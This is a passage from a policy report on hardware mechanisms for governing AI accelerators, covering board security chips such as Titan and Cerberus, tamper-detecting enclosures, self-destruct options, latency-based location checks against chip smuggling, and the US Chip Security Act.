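Adding a security function to the processor, package or memory requires help from the company that designs the accelerator. The circuit board is easier to change, and the largest data centre owners have for years fitted their own security chips to servers without redesigning the processors they buy. These chips check firmware and give each machine an identity. But Google and Microsoft use them to protect their data centres from hackers and dishonest suppliers, whereas a governance scheme has to guard against the data centre's owner.

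### Google's Titan

A processor typically reads its first instructions from a separate flash memory chip on the board. Anyone who alters the firmware in that chip controls the machine before the operating system or any security software has started. To guard against this, Google uses Titan, a small security chip whose first version dates from 2014. Titan is wired between the processor and the flash chip, so the processor can't read its firmware until Titan allows it.

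Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes the start-up sequence. When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset, a state in which it executes nothing. Titan runs a short program fixed in its own silicon, tests its memory, and checks the signature on its own firmware. It then reads the processor's firmware from the flash chip and checks that signature too. Titan lets the processor start only if the check succeeds. Google therefore knows what code a machine has run from its first instruction. Titan can do this for an ordinary server processor, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. A Google paper, *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, also describes trying the chip on a network card.

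Titan's method of assigning identities avoids the main weakness of Nvidia's H100, whose private key exists outside the chip for a time. Titan chips pass through a locked, automated room with nobody inside, at the company that tests them. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses. A provisioning machine signs a record containing the matching public key, and the record goes into Google's registry. The machine never receives the secret, and it loses its signing key if somebody unplugs it to take it away. The chips already have identities when they reach the board assemblers, who therefore have no secret to steal.

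Titan can also protect a log. Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) explain in *Titan in depth* that the chip ties each entry to a counter that only goes up and signs the two together, so that even someone with full control of the machine cannot alter or delete an entry unnoticed. This would meet one requirement of a usage log, that the owner cannot roll it back. The measurements would still have to come from the accelerator, because Titan monitors the firmware as it is read from the flash chip but not the accelerator's arithmetic. Titan would therefore sign an incorrect count if the accelerator under-reported its operations.

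Google has since helped develop an open-source successor called OpenTitan. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first version, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebook laptops, and that Google expected to have it in its data centres later that year. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, tested engineering samples and production chips against a strong attacker, and their tests led to several improvements.

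Rival states could inspect OpenTitan's design, and each could have the chip made by a manufacturer it trusts. OpenTitan also lets a buyer take over ownership of the chip and control its updates. Cloud companies want this feature, but it would cause trouble in a governance scheme, where the inspectorate would have to hold ownership and make sure the data centre could not take it back.

### Microsoft's Cerberus

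Microsoft contributed a similar design, Cerberus, to the Open Compute Project in 2017. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, the chip checks the firmware of the main processor, the management controller and peripherals such as network cards against a list of approved versions. Cerberus then reports its measurements to a central service, which determines whether the server may join Microsoft's Azure cloud.

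A server that fails the check can't host customers, so nobody at Microsoft gains by skipping it. A regulator couldn't keep failing servers out this way, because an owner under inspection runs its own network and can admit any machine.

Microsoft has also built a registry much like the one a governance scheme would need. In its Project Odyssey, suppliers upload signed lists of security chip identities to a database, backed by a ledger that permits additions but no changes. The identities can then be checked as the chips are built into boards, servers and racks, when they arrive at the data centre, and periodically in use. Microsoft expects this to expose any unauthorised swap of a motherboard. Lenovo, one of the suppliers, uses the process in its component factories and in the factories that assemble complete systems. An inspectorate could copy most of this if someone other than the owner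 ran the database.

A newer chip from Microsoft, one of the world's largest server buyers, shows how fast a large owner can act. The Azure Integrated HSM (hardware security module) stores customers' encryption keys inside the server instead of in a central machine. It doesn't count operations or identify accelerators. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, says that Microsoft was fitting it to all new Azure servers that year. Microsoft has since published the chip's firmware and an outside audit, according to its *Enforcing trust and transparency*. In October 2026 Microsoft founded a group with Marvell and Oracle to write a common specification, according to Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group to Standardize Data Center Hardware Security*.

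### Security hardware that owners can exchange

The industry has made such additions easier by moving security functions off the main board. The Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard plug-in card that carries the management controller and usually a security chip. Electronic Design lists Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the module's adopters.

Cost was one motive for putting the management controller on its own card. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) explains that fast memory and data connections require a main board with 14 or more layers of expensive material, while the much slower management controller needs only 8 or 10 layers of a cheaper material. A separate card also lets the owner replace the security hardware without redesigning the main board.

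The module has reached AI servers. Petrie and Aarne describe Nvidia's NVL72 rack as mostly compatible with the standard, with the same electrical connections on a slightly smaller card. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* lists a DC-SCM among the replaceable parts of a server tray, and its installation instructions show a security module plugging into a board that carries Nvidia GPUs. Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA+SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) publishes the complete board design of such a card. The card's root of trust is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

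A governance body could therefore design one card for many servers. But if a technician can replace the card in an ordinary repair, the owner can also remove it.

Amazon puts its security boundary in the network card instead. Its Nitro cards take over sensitive operations from the main processor and isolate customers who share a machine. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon was also replacing the network cards in its NVL72 racks with its own. Amazon began renting out these racks in July 2025. It had to adapt the server but could use Nvidia's GPU unchanged.

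### Two failures at Cisco

Cisco's network equipment provides a test of how well board-level security holds up. Since 2013, Cisco has built a "trust anchor" into many of its routers, switches and firewalls. Like Titan, the trust anchor checks the firmware before the device starts.

In May 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in the trust anchor. An attacker with administrator control of the device could disable the firmware check, because Cisco had put the trust anchor in a reprogrammable chip and had not adequately protected its configuration. The researchers showed that an attacker could gain this control remotely through a separate software flaw. Cisco fixed the software flaw and issued updates for the trust anchor. On most affected products, the update required reprogramming a hardware component on site, with some risk of leaving the device unusable.

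The flaw is more serious for governance than it was for Cisco's customers, because a hacker first had to gain administrator control, which the owner of an accelerator already has. A root of trust on the board must therefore withstand someone who controls all the other software on the machine. Titan's start-up program is one defence, since no update can change it. An FPGA can also be made secure if it verifies its own configuration, and Cloudflare chose a programmable chip that can do this for its card. An auditor would have to confirm that this protection was present and switched on.

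The second case involved two counterfeit Cisco switches, and the Finnish security company F-Secure published its analysis of them in July 2020. Their owner had discovered they were fake only when a software update stopped them from working. The counterfeiters had built the boards, so they had complete physical access to them. They got Cisco's own software to run on the boards by bypassing the checks meant to prevent this, in one case using a previously unknown flaw. F-Secure found no back door and thought the motive was probably money. Cisco later advised owners of that model to install newer software with additional checks for counterfeits.

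The counterfeit switches ran genuine software, so a report on the software alone would have looked correct without identifying the board as a fake. The counterfeiters went to this trouble for a fairly ordinary office switch. An accelerator sells for many times as much, and a government hiding a banned training run would have better engineers and more patience.

### Processors on new boards

A smuggler can replace the board and keep the processor, which is the valuable part. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2023 that workshops in China were taking the processors and memory chips off Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and soldering them to new boards that fit into AI servers. The United States had just extended its export restrictions to that card. Later reports described rebuilt cards with twice the original memory, and repair shops elsewhere have received cards with the processor removed.

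These were gaming cards, which have their memory in separate chips around the processor. A data centre accelerator has its memory in the same package as the processor, so a workshop would have fewer parts to move. But the package is larger, more expensive and probably easier to ruin.

The smuggler in Malaysia could have used the same trade to defeat a board-level identifier. If each of the 2,400 accelerators had come on a board with its own security chip, the smuggler could have shipped only the processors and left the boards behind. The security chips would still have held their keys and signed correct answers to an inspector's questions, and the approved firmware would still have been in the flash memory beside them. A board-level identifier doesn't show which processor is on the board unless the two are cryptographically bound.

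Binding the processor to the board's security chip requires a key in each. At final assembly, the factory would record the two chips' public keys together. At each start-up, each chip would then send the other a random number and check the signature on the reply. A processor moved to a new board would get no valid reply, and neither would a security chip whose processor had been removed.

Parts of this already exist. *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* (Russinovich and Kelly, 2022) describes Project Kirkland, which protects the connection between a server's processor and its Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip that stores secrets and start-up measurements. Before Kirkland, an attacker with physical access could eavesdrop on that connection or falsify the measurements. Kirkland uses cryptography to authenticate the processor and encrypt the secrets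 in transit. It needed only firmware updates.

Nvidia's hardware also has keys in both places. According to a reply on the company's developer forum, some H100 boards have an external security chip that comes before the die's security processors as the first link in the chain of checks. Nvidia issues the certificates for its external chips and doesn't support anyone else's, so an inspectorate that wanted to certify the pairs itself would need Nvidia to change that policy. A registry would also have to handle identities stored in different places. In the switches that link the GPUs of a GB200 rack, Nvidia stores the identity in an external chip, in the component's own silicon or in a Trusted Platform Module, depending on the component.

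Binding the security chip to the processor only reveals that the two have been separated. To prevent separation, the processor would have to refuse to work without the security chip, and that rule belongs in the processor's start-up code, which Nvidia writes. The rule would also complicate legitimate repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians who replace a faulty board would need a quick way to register the new pair, and smugglers would try to abuse it.

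The security chip on the board matters less once the processor has its own key and a rule about when to start. Caliptra, which could supply such a key, takes up about 1.6 million logic gates and 585 kilobytes of memory, according to Kelly. That is roughly 35 million transistors, or 0.04% of an H100. The die space costs almost nothing, so the main reasons to use a separate chip are that it can be ready sooner and that another company can make it.

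### The network card as an observer

A chip that guards the flash memory can't monitor what the accelerator computes. A network card at least has access to the data that leaves the machine, and Petrie and Aarne consider the card a strong candidate for their guarantee processor.

They argue that the network card is well placed because training runs of the size that regulators care about spread over many machines, which constantly exchange results through their network cards. The cards also have much of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, for example, handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, has programmable processors, and encrypts data as it passes. A network card is simpler than a server's main processor, which leaves fewer places for security flaws, and it can read the accelerator's memory directly. As Amazon has shown, it can also come from a company other than the accelerator's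 maker.

The card could control which machines work together as well as observe them. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the owner declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send to the devices on its list, and receives their public keys with the approval. It then creates a key to encrypt its outgoing data and sends that key, also encrypted, only to the approved devices. A machine not on the list can receive the data but can't read it. An authority could use this to cap the number of accelerators in a training run without learning anything about the model.

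The management module would be easier to replace than the network card because the accelerator's speed depends less on it. It also already has access to power readings. However, it sits off the main data path, so Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker could falsify its readings more easily.

Neither part can monitor the work done within one machine, and machines have become much larger. A typical H100 server has eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink connects 72 GPUs. Each can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack but only 50 through its network card, one-eighteenth as much.

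Whether this matters depends on what the rules limit. A Blackwell GPU working at 40% of its peak performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so a full rack performs about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>. One rack would need more than four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To finish sooner, an owner would have to combine many racks, and the traffic between them would pass through the cards. But a single rack could complete a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations in only 16 days, possibly without sending any traffic to other racks. One rack can also be enough to adapt an existing model for a forbidden purpose or to run it for users. A treaty that limited such uses would need monitoring closer to the chip.

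Even for large runs, the traffic between accelerators is hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to verify from this traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared. The analysis would need a small cluster that both sides trusted, and the strongest versions of the scheme would need new hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined owner could get around the scheme until researchers make substantial progress.

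An observer also has to cover every network out of the rack. In an NVL72, separate networks connect the GPUs to other racks, to storage and the internet, and to the management controllers. If cards monitored only the first network, an owner could save a half-trained model to storage and load it in another rack without the cards detecting it. Cloud companies would also object to replacing their existing hardware for managing and encrypting traffic, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly.

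### Speed and price against separation

A board-level part can reach new servers sooner than a circuit built into the processor, but only if the part already exists. Google and its partners worked on OpenTitan for about seven years before it shipped in a product, so a scheme meant to work by 2028 would have to adapt an existing chip or card.

The price is no obstacle. Even at $10 each, a high estimate for a small security chip, equipping 10 million accelerators would cost $100 million, or about 0.03% of their price if each sells for $30,000. Network cards are far more expensive, but a data centre has to buy them anyway, so the additional cost would be mostly for development and auditing.

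Supervision is harder because many companies assemble boards and servers, and each can work at several sites. Under Google's procedure for Titan, the assemblers never handle the chip's secret, but they could still leave the chip off. If they did so on one board in 200, 50,000 of 10 million accelerators would have no security chip. Counting the security chips delivered to each factory would not reliably detect this, because a dishonest assembler could throw the unused ones away.

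An auditor would do better to start from the processors. Nvidia already issues a certificate for each H100, so a registry could flag every certified processor that was never recorded as paired with a board. That would expose the 50,000 without anyone having to watch the assembly lines, but it would depend on Nvidia to list its processors honestly.

After delivery, the owner has the server and the tools and time to separate the security chip from the processor. A technician can remove a plug-in card in minutes, and moving processors to other boards is an established trade. Unless a sealed enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor, a board-level feature mainly deters owners who expect inspections and have something to lose. That may be enough for a cloud company under domestic regulation, but a buyer of smuggled accelerators would use them without the security chip.

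## Sealing the finished hardware: tamper-detecting enclosures

A sealed enclosure can keep a security chip together with the accelerator it monitors, because separating them requires breaking the enclosure open. A manufacturer or inspector can add an enclosure later than any other feature, either when a new accelerator leaves the factory or after it has been running in a data centre for years.

Makers of cryptographic coprocessors have sold them in sealed enclosures for decades. These coprocessors are small computers, usually on plug-in cards, that store secret keys for banks, governments and others who expect attacks. Erasing the keys when someone tampers with the enclosure leaves a thief with little of use, but an accelerator can still compute without its keys, so the same protection achieves less. Accelerators also produce far more heat, which makes them harder to seal.

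### IBM's coprocessors and the highest security level

The US standard FIPS 140 grades cryptographic devices from level 1 to level 4. At level 4, the enclosure must cover the device on every side and be very likely to detect any attempt to penetrate it. When it detects an attempt, the device must immediately erase its unencrypted keys. The device must also be protected against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which can make circuits malfunction.

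According to Tech Monitor, IBM's 4758 coprocessor was the first product to reach level 4, the top rating, under the original version of the standard. It erases its secrets if it detects penetration, radiation, unusual voltage, or extreme heat or cold. NIST, the US standards agency, certified a recent successor, the 4770, at the same level in *Certificate #4558*, which had a sunset date of September 21, 2026. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines.

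*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes how an earlier IBM model works. A flexible plastic sheet wraps the whole circuit, and hard resin covers the sheet. Fine conductive tracks run back and forth across the sheet in four layers, no more than 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. A monitoring circuit constantly measures their resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys. The layout of the tracks differs from unit to unit, so studying one unit is of limited help in attacking the next.

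The monitoring can never stop, so the device needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. If the battery runs flat, the keys are lost. Heat or vibration in transit can cause a false alarm, so such devices usually travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified the model for ambient temperatures of only 10 to 35 °C.

A coprocessor from HP reached level 4 with a much simpler design. Two covers press on the circuit board, and prying them off breaks a connection. The mesh in the covers is a single loop of tracks a millimetre wide. HP also sold a level 3 version, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version erases its keys at abnormal temperatures. Two devices with the same certificate can therefore take very different amounts of work to break into, so a treaty body would want to run its own tests.

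### A cover that provides its own key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery. The cover is a physically unclonable function, like the fingerprint circuits on a die, but it encloses a whole circuit board.

The cover is a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It contains two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross to form a mesh with 256 measuring points. At each point the two electrodes act as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Manufacturing irregularities change how much charge each point stores, typically by less than a thousandth. A circuit under the cover compares neighbouring points in pairs, which cancels most of the effect of temperature, and converts the 128 differences into a key.

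IBM's design needs a battery because its keys exist at all times, even in storage. The new design keeps the device's secrets encrypted in ordinary permanent memory and recreates the key that decrypts them at each start by measuring the cover, so the key does not exist while the power is off. If someone damages the cover during that time, the measurements change and the key is lost. The measurement takes about 0.4 seconds. While the device is running, the same electrodes monitor the cover, and an alarm erases the decrypted secrets.

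The researchers measured 115 covers and found enough variation for about four random bits per reading, after allowing for temperature changes. In three covers tested between −20 and +60 °C, usually no more than three to five of the 128 readings became unreliable. The researchers aged some covers with repeated cycles of heat and humidity, and most readings then returned to their original values. The exceptions were in flaps that resin would hold in place in the finished product.

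They then deliberately damaged several covers. In two tests, a single 0.3-millimetre hole put 47 and 127 of the 128 readings outside their original ranges. Detection was weaker after the researchers repaired the damage. After repairs to a 5-millimetre hole, 18 readings were wrong, which would leave an attacker about 62 bits to guess. After repairs to a small hole, only 8 were wrong. Immler and colleagues concede that a search of this size is no longer infeasible, and an owner under inspection may have a data centre full of accelerators to run it on.

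However, a second measurement, of each point's total capacitance, would still have raised an alarm in all these tests. The researchers also made the larger repair easier by doing part of it before fitting the cover. They were aiming for protection comparable to level 3 rather than level 4, using only parts that any maker of flexible circuit boards can supply.

Losing the cover's key matters only if the accelerator cannot work without it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the key to encrypt the firmware, or the settings that tune each chip. But they warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could use it on every accelerator, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. This kind of cover is therefore better at proving that nobody has opened an accelerator than at stopping someone from using an opened one.

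### A kilowatt of heat

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave the enclosure. The enclosure can surround both the chip and its cooler, or it can leave the cooler outside.

A boundary under the cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Immler and colleagues' cover would be unsuitable there because it contains about 0.13 millimetres of plastic insulation. With a typical plastic, conducting 1,200 watts through that layer over the area of two large dies would require a temperature difference of more than 400 °C. The mesh would have to be made of different materials or go around the cooler.

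If the enclosure surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the boundary. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so no coolant crosses the boundary.

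An enclosure that holds more accelerators needs larger openings for cooling water. If the water warms by 10 °C, one B200 needs about 1.7 litres a minute, which fits through a narrow tube, while a rack of 72 needs about 120 litres a minute. Either pipe is far wider than the 0.3-millimetre holes that the covers can detect, so the protection around the pipe matters as much as the mesh.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

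A small enclosure gives an intruder less surface to attack, and one around the chip can be installed early in the supply chain. However, a chip-level enclosure has to fit that chip closely, and the chip must encrypt everything it sends out. Enclosures for a tray or rack are quicker to design because they can follow standard dimensions, and they keep the connections between accelerators inside the protected area. But a single break-in exposes many accelerators, and the owner has to deal with all of them whenever one fails.

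Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. Of the 466 interruptions mentioned in the previous section, 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused about 327 of those, or roughly 0.14 per accelerator per year.

Most interruptions probably did not require replacing an accelerator. A restart is often enough, and some faults were in cables, switches and other parts that could stay outside the enclosure. There would therefore be fewer permanent failures inside the enclosure than interruptions, but the published total does not show how many fewer. The table compares the extreme case, in which every hardware interruption requires opening the enclosure, with an assumed case in which one in ten does. Both cases assume that failures are independent, so the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − e<sup>−*rn*</sup>, where *n* is the number of accelerators and *r*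 is the average number of failures per accelerator per year.

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Yearly chance of opening if every hardware interruption requires it | Yearly chance if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 67% | 11% |
| 72 | more than 99.9% | 64% |

Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen. If owners had to scrap the whole enclosure after the first failure, the last column would also show the share of accelerators lost each year. That loss is acceptable for single accelerators, since most of those lost would be broken anyway, but far too high for racks.

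Spare accelerators can make a permanently sealed rack more practical. If one interruption in ten caused a permanent failure, a rack of 72 would lose about four accelerators in four years. An owner who needed only 64 would have a 98% chance of still having enough. The eight spares add 12.5% to the cost of the chips, or 6 to 7% to the cost of the data centre, which is a little more than the 5% Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable under regulation. The rack's power supplies, pumps and switches would have to last equally long. Petrie and Aarne point out that spares work better in Nvidia's racks, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grids of its own chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

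The alternative is to let inspectors supervise repairs. At the lower failure rate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have about 1,400 repairs a year, or four a day, whatever the size of the enclosures. A small team on site could manage that. After each repair, the team would have to reseal the enclosure and, if the cover had been replaced, enrol the new cover's key. The owner might cause failures deliberately to get enclosures opened, so the team would need to watch for unusual failure rates.

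### Time and cost of retrofitting

Retrofitting existing accelerators avoids the wait for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop an enclosure with a separate secure processor that confirms an accelerator's location, and another year to mass-produce and install it. If work began at the end of 2026, the retrofit could be finished between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, compared with 2030 to 2034 for new circuits on the die.

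These dates are optimistic. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. In the same work, they estimate that making chips tamper-proof would take one to five years. Retrofitting also requires finding the accelerators and getting access to them, so it would cover hardware that owners report honestly but miss smuggled hardware.

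No one seems to have publicly demonstrated this kind of enclosure on an accelerator in 2025 or 2026. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) expressed hope for convincing prototypes of the complete system by the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart mention TamperSec, a company in the field, but no finished product.

There is no published price either. Petrie and Aarne's lowest figure for a tolerable burden is 1 to 2% of a data centre's cost, or roughly $600 to $1,200 for each $30,000 accelerator. That would have to cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor and their installation. Repairs could easily cost more than the enclosure. If a failure in a sealed group of eight meant scrapping seven working accelerators, the loss would average nearly $3,000 per accelerator per year, even at the lower failure rate.

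### How much protection an enclosure gives

Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the level 4 devices now on sale, although someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. They conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat. But they think that states can probably defeat them, and that outsiders can't say how much this would cost per device.

I find their pessimism about states reasonable. The makers publish little about their defences, so few outsiders have been able to test them thoroughly, and an intelligence service that found a way in would have no reason to announce it. But for governance, the effort needed to open each device matters more than whether a break-in is possible. A spy who wants one bank's keys needs to open one coprocessor, while a government that wants to train a large model in secret has to open thousands of enclosures.

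Suppose a skilled team needs a day to open each enclosure and succeeds nine times out of ten. With 2,400 separately sealed accelerators, ten teams would work for eight months and ruin about 240 accelerators. If the same accelerators were in sealed racks of 72, the teams would have only 34 enclosures to open and could finish in four days. Sealing accelerators individually makes getting into all of them much slower, even though each enclosure is no stronger.

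### Inspecting the seals

A government cheating in secret has to explain those 240 ruined accelerators to the inspectors and make the other 2,160 look untouched. Even imperfect seals may therefore be enough against secret cheating. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Tamper-evident enclosures would probably also be simpler to build, since they need neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip.

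Inspectors can partly make up for seals that are hard to read by checking more of them. The sample of 60 in the earlier example was large enough only if inspectors always recognised tampering. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need nearly 120. But a larger sample does not help if the owner has found a way to tamper that leaves no visible trace. Inspectors would need a different kind of evidence, such as the key from a cover like the one Immler and colleagues built, or video of the room.

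Cameras are already common in data centres. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre, adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view, and verifiably controlling who enters. The building then serves as the enclosure, which solves the problems of heat and repairs. Scher and Thiergart think that within two years inspectors could be jointly monitoring everything that goes in and out, and cite the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. But inspectors need lasting access to some of the owner's most sensitive sites.

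Sealing only the monitoring equipment would be less intrusive. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures for devices that record traffic between servers, with routine inspection of a random sample. These devices give off much less heat than accelerators, and a technician can replace a broken one without touching the accelerators. But the seal protects only the recorder, so inspectors would still have to check that the owner had not routed traffic around it.

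### When the owner no longer hides it

If a government expels the inspectors and breaks the seals openly, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator, not just erase its keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an optional response that permanently disables the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses inside it, which requires changes to the chip's design. For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would release a damaging voltage into the chip.

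Many owners would object to having a self-destruct mechanism in their data centres, particularly one that a foreign government had helped design. To address this, the 2025 design keeps the mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. It could still go off by accident. If one enclosure in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 separately sealed accelerators would lose about ten a year, worth $300,000 in total. If whole racks were sealed instead, a false alarm would be expected only about once every seven years, but it would destroy 72 accelerators worth more than $2 million.

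The mechanism also needs power, or an owner could disable it by unplugging the accelerator and waiting. The 2024 memo suggests batteries, a power supply during shipping, or a design that destroys the chip if the power runs out. The last option is the hardest to evade, but a long power cut could destroy an innocent owner's accelerators.

Even a successful self-destruct mechanism might only delay a determined state. In the example with ten teams, the government would still have 2,160 working accelerators after eight months. Eight months may be long enough for other governments to respond if they learn of the break-ins on the first day. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

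## Tracking without a new manufacturing step: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A government can also use features that accelerators already have, without changing how they are made. Each H100 has a device key and firmware that can sign a reply with it, so new software could check the location of chips that customers have been running for years. This doesn't add a counter or a seal, but it avoids waiting for a new generation of chips.

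Smuggling is the reason for the hurry. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly 190 times the shipment in the Malaysian case. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the dozen or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The true total is twice the known total if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times the known total if 90% does.

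*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### What a fast reply proves

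The most promising way to check a chip's location remotely is to time its reply. A server in a known place, say Singapore, sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the round trip took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction. Light covers about 1,500 km in that time, so the chip can be no farther away than that. Light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure, because the owner might have a radio link for part of the route.

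Either limit would have been enough in the Malaysian case. Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to have a large data centre, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a genuine reply within 13 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The method works much less well for a data centre in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, because light makes that return trip in less than a millisecond. Network equipment and signing also take time, and every additional millisecond adds 150 km to the limit.

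Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling, because a busy network can also cause one.

The reply has to be signed with a key stored inside the chip. Otherwise any computer in Malaysia could reply in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen. The owner could have that computer forward each question to the real accelerator, but Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the detour would add about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. An owner who had copied the key could avoid the detour, so the check depends on keeping the key inside the chip.

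*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares this timing method with others such as GPS. It concludes that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also considers a software-only version to be feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central registry of chips.

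The registry is necessary because a chip that never replies gives no information about where it is. If the Malaysian smuggler's 2,400 chips had been in a registry and required to reply every day, the authorities would have noticed within days that the replies had all stopped or become much slower, and could have started an investigation while the evidence was still recent. But the chips would have worked just as well in China, because a location check does not disable a chip.

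### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before shipping them abroad. These could include regular location checks made by contacting a server, and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

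The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions and compares them with the original. The mechanism can be in software, firmware or hardware, or be a physical measure, and the definition explicitly includes periodic audits at the customer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, lists three main options: inspections, attestations by companies (statements by a company, not signatures by a chip), and timed replies. Only one mechanism is required, and the Commerce Department chooses it.

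The revised version allows much more time than the original:

| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date if the act becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
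| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 |

The first requirement is limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. That rules out circuits that nobody has built yet, so for the first few years the act would depend on existing keys, firmware and human inspectors. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that could be in place in about a year, which matches the new deadline.

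Only the last provision could change what happens in the factory, and the word "may" in the revised text leaves that decision to Commerce. If the department used all the time allowed, it would issue the rule at the end of 2030. A designer who waited for the rule and then took Nvidia's usual three years would have compliant chips in late 2033 at the earliest. Commerce could shorten this wait considerably by announcing early what it intended to require.

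Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic". Owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The smuggler's staged installation in Malaysia supports this objection. Another provision lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman would make this record-keeping compulsory, partly because the record could later help verify a treaty. The record would also be the registry that location checks need.

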